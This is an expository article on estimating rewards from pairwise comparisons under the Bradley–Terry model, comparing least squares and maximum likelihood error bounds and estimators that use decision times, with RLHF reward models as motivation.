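# Estimating rewards from pairwise comparisons: error bounds for least squares and maximum likelihood

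## Comparison data, two estimators and the meaning of an error bound

In a paired comparison, a judge looks at two options and reports only which one is better. From many such reports, a statistician or a learning algorithm estimates a number for each option, called its reward. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a model of paired comparison in 1927, and Ernst Zermelo published another in 1928 for rating chess players. Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and it is now named after them. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists uses that include journal citations, wine tasting and the development of large language models.

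Much of the recent interest in estimating rewards from comparisons comes from language models. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps: developers train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences for training a reward model, and optimise the language model against that reward model. Errors in the estimated reward affect the last step, so it matters how large they can be.

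An estimator is a rule for estimating the rewards from the comparison data. Least squares has an explicit formula, but maximum likelihood generally has none, so a computer has to search for the solution. To compare them, we need a model of how people choose, a definition of each estimator, and an understanding of what an error bound guarantees.

### Choice probabilities and rewards

Let option $a$ have reward $r(a)$. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that $a$ beats $b$ as

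$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When two options have equal rewards, each wins with probability 1/2. The better option wins 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. The log odds of a win (the logarithm of the ratio of the win probability to the loss probability) equal the reward difference. Some papers write the same model with positive strengths $w = e^{r}$, so that $a$ beats $b$ with probability $w_a/(w_a + w_b)$.

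One can derive the formula by supposing that the judge perceives each reward with some random noise and picks whichever option looks better at that moment. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows that independent noise with a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) yields the logistic function. Normally distributed noise yields Thurstone's model, which replaces $\sigma$ with the cumulative normal distribution. Statisticians call this the probit link, where a link function is any increasing function that turns a reward difference into a choice probability. Hamilton and colleagues report that the logistic and probit versions usually give very similar fits in practice.

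*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) treats both models together. It requires the link $F$ to satisfy $F(t) = 1 - F(-t)$, so the order in which the judge sees the two options has no effect. Real judges can break this rule. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), which uses language models as judges, adds a separate correction for position bias.

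With thousands of possible answers to each question, nobody can estimate a free-standing number for every one of them. The usual remedy is to describe an option by a vector $\phi(a)$ of $d$ known features and to assume a linear reward, $r(a) = \phi(a)^\top\theta^*$. The unknown is now the reward parameter $\theta^*$, a list of $d$ weights. Only the feature difference $x = \phi(a) - \phi(b)$ enters a comparison. Writing $y = 1$ if $a$ wins and $y = 0$ if $b$ wins, the model becomes

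$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(x^\top\theta^*).$$

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) take $\phi$ for a language model to be the pre-trained network with its last layer removed, and hold it fixed. They acknowledge that reward training can also change the features in InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. The linear theory therefore covers only the last layer of such a reward model.

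Ranking a list of separate items, such as chess players, is a special case in which each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others. Then $\theta^*$ is the list of rewards, and $x$ has a 1 in the position of one item, a −1 in the position of its opponent and zeros elsewhere. Results for general features therefore apply to rankings, and much of the older literature on rankings is about this case.

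### What the answers cannot determine

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, so comparison data cannot determine the constant and it must be fixed by convention. Shah and colleagues make the rewards sum to zero. Another common choice is to set the reward of one reference item to zero. The convention hardly matters. Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov (2024) prove in *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data* that the least squares estimate of the difference between any two items is the same under every such constraint.

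The scale of the rewards is also a convention. Doubling both the rewards and the judge's noise does not change the probabilities, so the model has to assume a noise level. The logistic function above fixes that level, and reward is therefore in units of log odds.

Comparison data can leave more than one constant undetermined. If judges only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own free constant, and Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward becomes unique once the reward of some reference answer is known. For separate items, whether there is only one free constant depends on whether the comparison graph is connected, where the graph has an edge between any two items that somebody has compared. If judges compare French wines only with each other and Italian wines only with each other, raising every Italian reward by the same amount has no observable effect. Singh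 and colleagues prove that the least-squares solution is unique if and only if the graph is connected.

With general features, the data give no information about $\theta^*$ along any direction $v$ for which $x^\top v = 0$ in every comparison. For instance, if the two answers in each pair always have equal length, the weight on length could be anything. Zhu and colleagues keep the sum-to-zero constraint in this setting, but it seems out of place because the all-ones vector has no special role when the features are arbitrary. Identifying $\theta^*$ instead requires the feature differences to span all the directions in which it could vary.

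### Two first-order conditions

Least squares fits a number $z_i$, a noisy measurement of the reward difference $x_i^\top\theta^*$ in comparison $i$. Graded judgments provide this measurement directly. For example, Singh and colleagues use the point spreads of 1,320 basketball games. When the answers are only wins and losses, *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) compares each pair many times and uses the observed log odds as $z_i$. A single 0-or-1 label can't be used as $z_i$ because its mean is $\sigma(x_i^\top\theta^*)$, not $x_i^\top\theta^*$.

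The least-squares estimator minimises $\sum_i (z_i - x_i^\top\theta)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives its first-order condition,

$$\sum_i (z_i - x_i^\top\theta)\,x_i = 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)\theta = \sum_i z_i x_i .$$

The unknown $\theta$ appears linearly, multiplied by a matrix that depends only on which pairs the judges compared. Inverting the matrix gives the estimate in one step. (For separate items the matrix always has the all-ones vector in its null space, so one uses the pseudo-inverse, which amounts to imposing the sum-to-zero constraint.)

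The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) is the $\theta$ that makes the observed wins and losses most probable. It maximises

$$\sum_i \Big[y_i \log\sigma(x_i^\top\theta) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(x_i^\top\theta)\big)\Big].$$

The logistic function has derivative $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$, and on differentiating the sum this factor cancels against the denominators that come from the logarithms. What remains is

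$$\sum_i \big(y_i - \sigma(x_i^\top\theta)\big)\,x_i = 0.$$

As in the least-squares condition, each term is a residual, observed minus predicted, times the feature difference. But $\theta$ now appears inside $\sigma$, once for every distinct $x_i$, and in general it cannot be isolated by rearranging the equation. Under the probit link the cancellation also fails, so each residual has an extra weight that depends on $\theta$.

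When each item has its own reward parameter, its expected number of wins at the MLE equals the number it actually won. The lecture slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe an iterative algorithm for finding the MLE. If an item wins more often than the current estimate predicts, its residuals have a positive sum and the algorithm raises its reward. If the item wins less often, the algorithm lowers its reward. The procedure is logistic regression on feature differences. The log-likelihood is concave, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

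The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is not always finite, however. If the items in one group win every comparison against items outside it, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two groups grows. Hamilton and colleagues cite a condition from 1957 that rules this out: however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other at least once. Least squares on graded data needs only a connected graph. Least squares on log odds has a stricter requirement than maximum likelihood, since a single pair with a 100–0 record has infinite log odds, even when the rest of the data would keep the MLE finite. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* mentions penalised or bias-reduced likelihood as a common remedy when data are scarce or one-sided.

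### Three items, two estimates

Suppose judges compare each pair of items A, B and C 100 times. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times and A beats C 90 times.

The observed log odds are $\log(60/40) \approx 0.41$ for A over B, the same for B over C, and $\log(90/10) \approx 2.20$ for A over C. Since 0.41 + 0.41 is well below 2.20, no set of rewards matches all three exactly, and each estimator gives a compromise. By symmetry, both put B halfway between A and C, so A − B and B − C are the same difference, denoted $u$, and A − C is $2u$.

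Least squares minimises $2(u - 0.41)^2 + (2u - 2.20)^2$. The derivative vanishes when $3u = 0.41 + 2.20$, so $u \approx 0.87$.

For the MLE, A's wins have to match. A won 150 of its 200 comparisons, and so

$$\sigma(u) + \sigma(2u) = 1.5.$$

Newton's method, started from $u = 0$, goes to 0.667, then 0.753, then 0.756, where it settles. This equation is a cubic in $e^{-u}$, so we could also solve it with algebra, but that approach does not work for many items or arbitrary features.

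| Pair | Observed wins | Log odds | Standard error of log odds | Fitted wins, least squares | Fitted wins, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 70 | 68 |
| B over C | 60 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 70 | 68 |
| A over C | 90 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 85 | 82 |

The least squares estimate (0.87) is higher than the maximum likelihood estimate (0.76) mostly because the three log odds have different standard errors. Hendrickx and colleagues work out how noise in a win rate carries over to its log odds. With $k$ comparisons and true win probability $p$, the win rate has variance $p(1-p)/k$. The log odds respond to a small change in the win rate with slope $1/(p(1-p))$, so their variance is about $1/(k\,p(1-p))$. This variance is small near $p = 0.5$ but 2.7 times as large at 90% as at 60%, because at 90% a few more or fewer wins change the log odds a lot. Unweighted least squares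 still gives all three log odds equal weight, so the noisy 2.20 for A over C pulls the estimate up. Maximum likelihood uses win counts, in which an extra win for A over C counts no more than an extra win for A over B.

Weighting the pairs is the obvious remedy, and Singh and colleagues point out that the explicit formula still applies, with weighted versions of the matrix and the totals. With weights $p(1-p)$ taken from the observed win rates, the example gives $u \approx 0.70$, which is now below the MLE. The observed win rate for the A–C pair is 90%, but the fitted rate is only 82%, so the pair gets too little weight. Newton's method avoids this by recomputing both the weights and the responses from the current fit at every step. Each step is a weighted least-squares problem with an explicit solution, although the sequence as a whole has no explicit formula.

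The two estimators differ in this example only because the three log odds contradict one another. If A had beaten C 69 times, the log odds would have added up almost perfectly and the estimators would have agreed to two decimal places. On a comparison graph without cycles, they always agree provided no pair has a perfect record, because both can match every pair exactly. The contradiction in this example is also large. Under the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, chance would produce a mismatch this large only about once in a thousand samples, so an analyst who saw these counts would have reason to doubt the model before worrying about the estimator.

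Using the probit link changes little except the units. Least squares on normal quantiles gives $u \approx 0.51$ instead of 0.87, but the fitted win rates are still 70% and 85%.

### What an error bound states

Zhu and colleagues prove a typical error bound for maximum likelihood. Assume that rewards are linear in known features, that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model independently of one another, that features and $\theta^*$ have bounded length (at most $L$ and $B$), and that the estimator searches only among parameters within that limit. Then for any $\lambda > 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

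$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the estimate, $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $\gamma$ is the minimum slope of the link over the reward differences that the assumptions allow. The paper gives no value for the constant $C$, so the bound describes how the error shrinks but doesn't provide a numerical margin of error to report with an estimate. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the main term. With $d = 100$ parameters, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases that term by only about 2%. The term with $\lambda$ is a technical allowance for directions that the data miss, and it can be set to zero when there are none.

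The probability is over the judges' answers, with the pairs held fixed, so proving a bound for a learner that picks its next pair after seeing earlier answers requires a different argument. If the assumptions fail, as they probably do for the three-item counts, there is no true $\theta^*$ for the estimate to be close to.

The norm on the left deserves the most attention. Let $\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ be the data covariance. The data-weighted norm of an error $v = \hat\theta - \theta^*$ is

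$$\|v\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v} = \sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i (x_i^\top v)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the typical error in the estimated reward difference, averaged over the pairs that the judges compared. It does not include errors in directions that no comparison measured. Ordinary distance would include them, which would make it useless here because those errors can be arbitrarily large whatever the estimator.

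Even where the data cover every direction, the error in ordinary distance depends on both the number of comparisons and the choice of pairs. For separate items, $\Sigma$ is the Laplacian matrix of the comparison graph, and Shah and colleagues bound the squared data-weighted error of the MLE by a multiple of $d/n$ for any comparison graph. Their bound on the squared ordinary distance has an extra factor, one over the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. If judges compare ten items in a chain, each only with its neighbours, this factor is about 20 times as large as if they spread the same number of comparisons evenly over all 45 pairs. Errors add up along the chain, so the two ends are hard to place relative to each other. The data-weighted norm does not measure this error, because nobody compared the two ends.

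Other papers use different error measures. Hendrickx and colleagues measure the relative error of the strengths $e^{r}$, and Singh and colleagues measure the largest error over all items when the list is long. Bounds in different norms can be compared only after they are converted to the same norm.

A smaller bound does not mean a better estimator. When a judge ranks $K$ answers at once, one can maximise the likelihood of the whole ranking or split the ranking into pairs and treat those as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for each estimator, and only the whole-ranking bound contains a factor $K^4$ under the square root. Yet the whole-ranking estimator has the smaller variance in large samples, and they attribute the $K^4$ to a loose proof.

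Estimation error also differs from prediction error, the error in the predicted probability of the next answer, which people often care about more. Prediction error can be tiny even when the estimated rewards are badly off. Under the logistic link, a true reward difference of 5 and an estimated difference of 7 both imply that the better option nearly always wins, and the two probabilities differ by less than 0.006. Accurate reward differences, however, guarantee accurate predictions, because the slope of the logistic link never exceeds 1/4 and the error in the probability is therefore at most a quarter of the error in the reward difference.

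The other quantity is the reward lost by acting on the estimate. When a learner chooses repeatedly, the total of these losses is called regret. For a policy trained once, Zhu and colleagues define the loss as the average true reward of the best option minus that of the option with the highest estimated reward. In the three-item example, least squares and maximum likelihood give different values for every difference, but both rank A first, so neither choice loses anything if A is in fact best. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which choosing the one the MLE ranks first loses at least 0.1 in expected reward at every sample size above one, even though their error bound holds there too.

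## The case for least squares with an explicit solution

Least squares has a formula for its estimate, and so it also has a formula for its error. Suppose each measurement equals the true reward difference plus noise with mean zero, $z_i = x_i^\top\theta^* + \varepsilon_i$. Substituting this into the first-order condition and subtracting $\theta^*$ gives

$$\hat\theta - \theta^* = \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_i \varepsilon_i x_i .$$

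This identity holds exactly for any number of comparisons. The experimenter knows the matrix before anyone answers, so all the randomness is in the sum, which is a weighted sum of independent errors. The MLE has no such identity because $\theta$ appears inside $\sigma$, so proofs about it have to approximate its first-order condition near the true $\theta$ and bound the approximation error.

One practical use of the explicit solution is planning which comparisons to collect. If the noise has variance $s^2$, the estimate of any reward difference $v^\top\theta^*$ has variance $s^2\,v^\top(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top)^{-1}v$. In the earlier example of ten items in a chain, 900 graded comparisons give a standard error of $0.3s$ for the difference between the two end items. If judges spread the same number of comparisons evenly over all pairs, the standard error is $0.1s$. Work on optimal designs for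 ratings and rankings starts from this kind of calculation.

### A bound for pairs fixed in advance

To turn the identity into an error bound, we assume that the pairs are fixed before any answers are seen (a fixed design) and that the errors are independent and sub-Gaussian with scale $s$. Sub-Gaussian means that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda\varepsilon}] \le e^{\lambda^2 s^2/2}$ for every real $\lambda$. Roughly, this makes large errors no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Mean-zero noise that stays within an interval of length 1 is sub-Gaussian with $s = 1/2$.

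Now rescale the noise sum by defining

$$g = \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1/2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i x_i, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma = \frac{\|g\|}{\sqrt n}.$$

The rescaling removes the effect of the choice of pairs. The component of $g$ along any unit vector is a weighted sum of the errors whose squared weights add up to 1, so it is sub-Gaussian with scale $s$. A vector with $d$ such components has length about $s\sqrt d$, so the typical error is about $s\sqrt{d/n}$.

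A guarantee with probability $1-\delta$ has to cover all directions at once. *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* (2026) uses a standard covering argument. One picks a finite set of directions dense enough that the length of $g$ is at most twice its largest component along any of them. About $5^d$ directions are enough. Applying the sub-Gaussian tail bound to each direction and adding up the failure probabilities costs a term $\log(5^d)$, which is proportional to $d$. The result is

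$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma \;\le\; C s\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors*, prove a sharper version with every constant written out:

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma^2 \;\le\; \frac{s^2\big(d+2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}+2\log(1/\delta)\big)}{n}.$$

They note that little room for improvement remains when the noise is normal, because the average squared error is then exactly $s^2d/n$.

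With $d = 100$, $n = 10{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and both $s$ and $C$ set to 1, the simple form gives $\sqrt{103/10{,}000} \approx 0.10$. The sharper bound gives 0.12, and working through the constants of the covering argument gives 0.36. So the bound of Hsu and colleagues can serve as a margin of error if one knows $s$.

The main theoretical attraction of least squares is that its error bound does not depend on the slope of a link function, because the model has no link function. Zhu and colleagues' bound for the MLE has the same $d$, $n$ and $\delta$ but also a slope factor $1/\gamma$, which is about 22 if reward differences can reach 3 and about 150 if they can reach 5.

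Like the bound for the MLE, this bound does not cover a learner that picks pairs after seeing earlier answers. *The lower tail of random quadratic forms* (2013) also cautions that fixed-design results do not indicate how well an estimator predicts on new data. If new pairs come from the same distribution as the old ones, extending the bound to them first requires showing that the sample covers every direction about as well as the distribution does. *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* does this by bounding the smallest eigenvalue of the sample matrix from below, which works only above a certain sample size.

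### Which comparison data fit the analysis

The analysis requires a number $z_i$ with mean $x_i^\top\theta^*$. Graded answers provide such a number if judges use the scale in proportion to the reward difference. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mention ratings and slider bars as ways to collect graded answers, but object that these complicate the interface and require more thought from judges.

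Win-or-loss labels also fit if the link is linear, $P(y=1\mid x) = 1/2 + x^\top\theta^*$. Then $z = y - 1/2$ has mean $x^\top\theta^*$, its noise has scale $1/2$, and the example bound falls from 0.10 to 0.05. However, a linear link can't hold over a wide range of rewards. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, a linear link implies that A beats C 110% of the time.

The remaining possibility is to convert the answers into a quantity whose mean is at least approximately linear in $\theta$, such as the log odds that Hendrickx and colleagues regress on comparison graphs. But the noise then depends on the slope of the link, because the variance of the log odds is inversely proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is the slope of the logistic function. So even when the slope does not appear explicitly in the bound, it still affects the bound through the value of $s$.

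### Regressing binary labels directly

For small reward differences, a linear regression on the 0-or-1 labels is nearly right even without the conversion. The logistic function has slope 1/4 at zero, so $\sigma(u) \approx 1/2 + u/4$, and one can regress $y - 1/2$ on $x$ and multiply the coefficients by 4. At $u = 0.5$, the linear approximation gives 0.625, and the true probability is 0.6225.

At $u = 3$, the true probability is 0.953, but the line gives 1.25, which is not a valid probability. If judges repeatedly compare a single pair whose rewards differ by 3, the regression's estimate of that difference converges to $4 \times (0.953 - 0.5) \approx 1.81$.

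This problem does not show up in the error bound, because Hsu and colleagues bound the distance from the estimate to the best linear fit to the means, without assuming that the means are linear. The bound holds for raw labels, with $s = 1/2$, but the best linear fit is no longer $\theta^*$, so more data bring the estimate closer to the wrong value.

The shrinkage generally differs between weights, so it can change the ranking of options, whereas shrinking all the weights by the same factor would not. Suppose two features have true weights 1 and 4. In half the comparisons the options differ by one unit of feature 1, and in the other half by one unit of feature 2. The regression converges to weights of 0.92 and 1.93, so a ratio of 4 becomes a ratio of about 2. An option with three units of feature 1 has a true reward of 3, and an option with one unit of feature 2 has a true reward of 4. Their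 estimated rewards are 2.77 and 1.93, so the regression ranks the worse option higher, and more comparisons do not correct this. Logistic regression on the same labels converges to the correct weights.

### Brillinger's exception

In the early 1980s the statistician David Brillinger found a condition under which this distortion is uniform. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution, linear regression finds the right direction for $\theta^*$ whatever the shape of the link. *Merging Two Cultures* (2021) derives the result from Stein's lemma, an integration by parts for normal variables. For comparisons with mean-zero features and covariance $\Sigma$, the lemma gives

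$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\tfrac12)\,x\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(x^\top\theta^*)\,x\big] = k\,\Sigma\,\theta^*, \qquad k = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(x^\top\theta^*)\big].$$

Least squares multiplies the left side by $\Sigma^{-1}$, so its estimate converges to $k\theta^*$, where $k > 0$ is the average slope of the link.

The argument does not require normality. *Estimation of the Directions for Unknown Parameters in Semiparametric Models* (2023) proves the same result for elliptical distributions, whose density is constant on ellipsoids. If we rescale the features so that the ellipsoids become spheres, then rotate the axes so that the first one points along $\theta^*$, the label depends on the features only through the first coordinate. By symmetry, every other coordinate has mean zero given the first, so it contributes nothing to the regression.

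The estimate also converges quickly. *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (2016) finds that the error in the direction shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, and *The Lagrange approach in the monotone single index model* (2018) stresses that this rate holds no matter how badly the straight line fits the data.

The length of the estimate still needs correcting. If reward differences have a standard deviation of 3, $k$ is about 0.115, and multiplying the coefficients by 4 yields a vector only 46% as long as $\theta^*$. *Scalable Approximations for Generalized Linear Problems* (2016) finds the right factor $c$ by solving one equation in one unknown, which for the logistic link is $c\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(c\,x^\top\beta)] = 1$, where $\beta$ is the least-squares coefficient vector. This takes much less computation than searching over all $d$ parameters. The step is unnecessary if the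 goal is only to rank options, because ranking depends only on the estimate's direction.

Comparison data often violate the elliptical symmetry condition. Examples include rankings of separate items, where each $x$ has a single 1 and a single −1, and the two-feature example, where every $x$ lies on one of two axes. Pairs selected by a learner will usually violate it as well. For the features of a language model, one would have to check whether the condition holds. The exception explains why linear regression on labels sometimes works surprisingly well, but it gives no guarantee for an arbitrary set of pairs.

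### Choices combined with decision times

Li and colleagues obtain a linear quantity by also recording how long each choice takes. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close. In one of their examples, users of an online shop choose whether to buy or skip each product. Users skip nearly everything, so the choices hardly differ between products, but a fast skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one.

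They use a simple version of the drift-diffusion model from psychology. After a fixed non-decision time, in which the person takes in the two options, evidence starts at zero and moves as

$$E(\tau) = u\,\tau + B(\tau), \qquad u = x^\top\theta^*,$$

where $B$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk with variance $\tau$ after time $\tau$. The person picks the first option if the evidence reaches a barrier at $+h$ and the second if it reaches $-h$. Let $c = \pm 1$ denote the choice and $t$ the decision time, excluding the non-decision time. A higher barrier describes a more cautious person, who decides more slowly and more consistently. The model implies

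$$P(c=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2hu}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[c] = \tanh(hu), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{h}{u}\tanh(hu),$$

with $\mathbb{E}[t] = h^2$ when $u = 0$. The choices on their own therefore follow the Bradley–Terry model, with log odds of $2hu$.

Dividing the mean choice by the mean decision time cancels the hyperbolic tangents:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} = \frac{u}{h} = x^\top\frac{\theta^*}{h}.$$

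This identity has a simpler explanation. When the person decides, the evidence equals $hc$. The Brownian part averages to zero, so the mean evidence is the drift times the mean decision time, $h\,\mathbb{E}[c] = u\,\mathbb{E}[t]$. This holds whether the choice was close or nearly certain.

The estimator is then ordinary least squares on these ratios. If judges answer pair $x$ a total of $n_x$ times,

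$$\hat\theta = \Big(\sum_x n_x\,x x^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_x n_x\,x\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n_x} c_{x,i}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n_x} t_{x,i}} .$$

It estimates $\theta^*/h$, which ranks the options in the same order as $\theta^*$, so nobody needs to know the barrier.

The formula needs repeated answers to each pair, because the mean of a ratio differs from the ratio of the means. Dividing a single choice by a single time overstates the drift on average. With $h = 1$, the average of $c/t$ is 1.83 times the true drift when the drift is close to zero and 1.33 times when it is 3. Ten answers per pair reduce the excess near zero to about 7%. Because of this small remaining bias, the fixed-design bound does not apply directly to the ratios.

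### The two variance theorems

Li and colleagues compare their estimator with logistic regression on the choices alone. Both theorems describe the limit in which each pair receives $n$ answers and $n$ grows. After converting both estimators to the units of $\theta^*$, the variance of the estimate of $v^\top\theta^*$, multiplied by $n$, approaches

$$\text{choices only:}\quad v^\top\Big(\sum_x h^2\,\mathbb{V}[c_x]\,x x^\top\Big)^{-1}v,$$

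$$\text{choices and times:}\quad \text{at most}\;\; v^\top\Big(\sum_x \big[\min_{x'}\mathbb{E}[t_{x'}]\big]\,x x^\top\Big)^{-1}v .$$

A larger weight on $x x^\top$ means more information and a smaller variance for the estimate. With choices alone, each pair has its own weight, proportional to the variance of the choice, $\mathbb{V}[c] = 1-\tanh^2(hu)$. This variance falls exponentially as one option becomes clearly better than the other. With decision times included, the weight is a mean decision time, which falls only in proportion to $1/u$. The table gives both weights for one pair and $h = 1$.

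| Drift $u$ | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time | Choice variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.42 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 0.071 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.0099 | 34 |

Logistic regression needs about 34 times as many answers for the same accuracy when the drift is 3, but decision times do not improve the accuracy when the drift is 0.

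The decision time is the right weight because the drift of a Brownian path observed for a total time $T$ can be estimated with variance $1/T$. Easy questions are less informative than hard ones only because they take less time to answer.

With several pairs, the comparison is less clear. The theorem applies the shortest mean decision time to every pair, so a single obvious pair lowers the weight of all the others, and the resulting expression is only an upper bound on the variance. Li and colleagues say that for weak preferences the theory alone does not show which estimator is better, and this caution is justified. Take one feature, $\theta^* = 10$ and $h = 1$, with one pair at $x = 1$ and 100 pairs at $x = 0.1$. The upper bound for least squares is 5.0, while the exact variance, given by an intermediate step of their proof, is 2.83. Logistic regression has a variance of 2.38, so it is the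 better estimator here. Unweighted least squares relies heavily on the pair at $x = 1$, whose ratio is noisy because the decisions are so quick.

Li and colleagues also prove finite-sample bounds for a single pair, but these are much less favourable to decision times. With $h = 1$ and a drift of 3, the exponent that controls the failure probability is 2.8 times as large with decision times as without them. Below a drift of about 2.2, the choice-only bound is better. They warn that their proof technique may have made these weights worse than necessary, and they leave a finite-sample bound for the whole vector $\theta^*$ to future work.

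Dividing by a random average is probably a greater obstacle to such a bound than heavy tails. Li and colleagues prove that decision times are sub-exponential, meaning that long times are more common than under a normal distribution but still rare. *Concentration inequalities for polynomials in α-sub-exponential random variables* (2019) extends the fixed-design bound to noise of this type.

### Simulations on three datasets

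Li and colleagues first tested estimation on synthetic problems with ten options in five dimensions. Each run used 50 questions and recorded whether the estimate identified the best option. As they scaled up the preferences, logistic regression at first improved, because the best option stood out more, and then got worse, because nearly all the answers became predictable. Concentrating on close pairs, which required giving the algorithm the true $\theta^*$, helped for moderately strong preferences. The estimator that used decision times did better than both, especially for strong preferences.

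They then used three datasets of real food choices. They fitted a diffusion model for each participant and used it to generate new choices and times.

| Dataset | Participants | Questions per participant | Parameters in $\theta^*$ | Mean barrier | Mean non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles between two foods | 42 | 60–200 | 5 | 1.44 | 0.75 s |
| Snack against a fixed reference snack | 31 | 167–170 after cleaning | 17 | 1.10 | 0.37 s |
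| Choice between two snacks | 39 | 49–100 | 21 | 1.34 | 0.64 s |

The task was to find a participant's favourite option within a limited number of seconds. The algorithm divides the time into phases. In each phase it asks questions, estimates $\theta^*$ and discards the options with the lowest estimated rewards. Li and colleagues ran 300 simulations for each participant and each version of the algorithm.

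On all three datasets, adding decision times reduced the probability of choosing the wrong favourite compared with logistic regression on choices. Asking mostly about close pairs did worse than either, partly because the algorithm had to estimate which pairs were close and partly because people take longer to answer them. Least squares on log odds and a method that combines log odds with decision times were both less consistent than the new estimator.

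These results support the estimator only if the diffusion model is right, because the same model generated the answers. The estimator was not tested directly on participants' recorded times, so the simulations can't show how well it would work when people are distracted or tired, or when their caution changes between questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reliable times may be hard to get from crowdworkers, whose attention varies.

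### Non-decision time and later estimators

The estimator also assumes that the non-decision time is constant and known. In the simulations, using the full response time instead of the decision time made almost no difference to finding the best option, but it can change the estimated rewards substantially. With $h = 1$ and a non-decision time of 0.7 seconds, the ratio is 0.28 for a drift of 0.5 and 0.96 for a drift of 3, so a sixfold difference in drift becomes a 3.4-fold difference in the ratio. The ratio never exceeds $1/0.7 \approx 1.4$, however large the drift. Linear regression on labels causes the same kind of distortion, but more severely. The problem is likely to be worse for comparisons of long texts, because reading time varies between pairs.

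Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, remove the need for repeated answers. They first fit a rough reward difference $r_0(x)$, for instance by logistic regression, and a mean decision time $\bar t(x)$. With $h = 1$, they then choose $r$ to minimise the average of

$$\big(c - (t-\bar t(x))\,r_0(x) - r(x)\,\bar t(x)\big)^2 .$$

The observed time $t$ is no longer in a denominator, so one answer per pair is enough. The middle term makes the loss "Neyman-orthogonal", which means small errors in $r_0$ and $\bar t$ have no first-order effect on the final estimate. When rewards are linear in the features, the second stage is again least squares with an explicit solution.

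The estimator of Sawarni and colleagues has large-sample variance $A^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\bar t^3 x x^\top]\,A^{-1}$ with $A = \mathbb{E}[\bar t^2 x x^\top]$. This expression contains averages over the pairs, whereas the bound of Li and colleagues contains a minimum. Sawarni and colleagues prove that their variance is never larger than that of logistic regression. In the example with 101 pairs, it is 1.27, compared with 2.38 for logistic regression and 2.83 for the unweighted ratios. As $\theta^*$ grows, the variance of logistic regression increases exponentially, while theirs increases only polynomially.

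In one experiment, reward models were trained on 2,000 simulated comparisons from random neural networks. At a barrier of 2.5, the mean squared error was 20.2 with the logistic loss and 10.1 with the orthogonal loss. The loss from acting on the estimates fell much less, from 0.376 to 0.309. At a barrier of 0.5, an ordinary squared loss with decision times gave the same loss from acting on the estimates as the orthogonal loss did. Another experiment used real image pairs from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, but the choices and times were again simulated.

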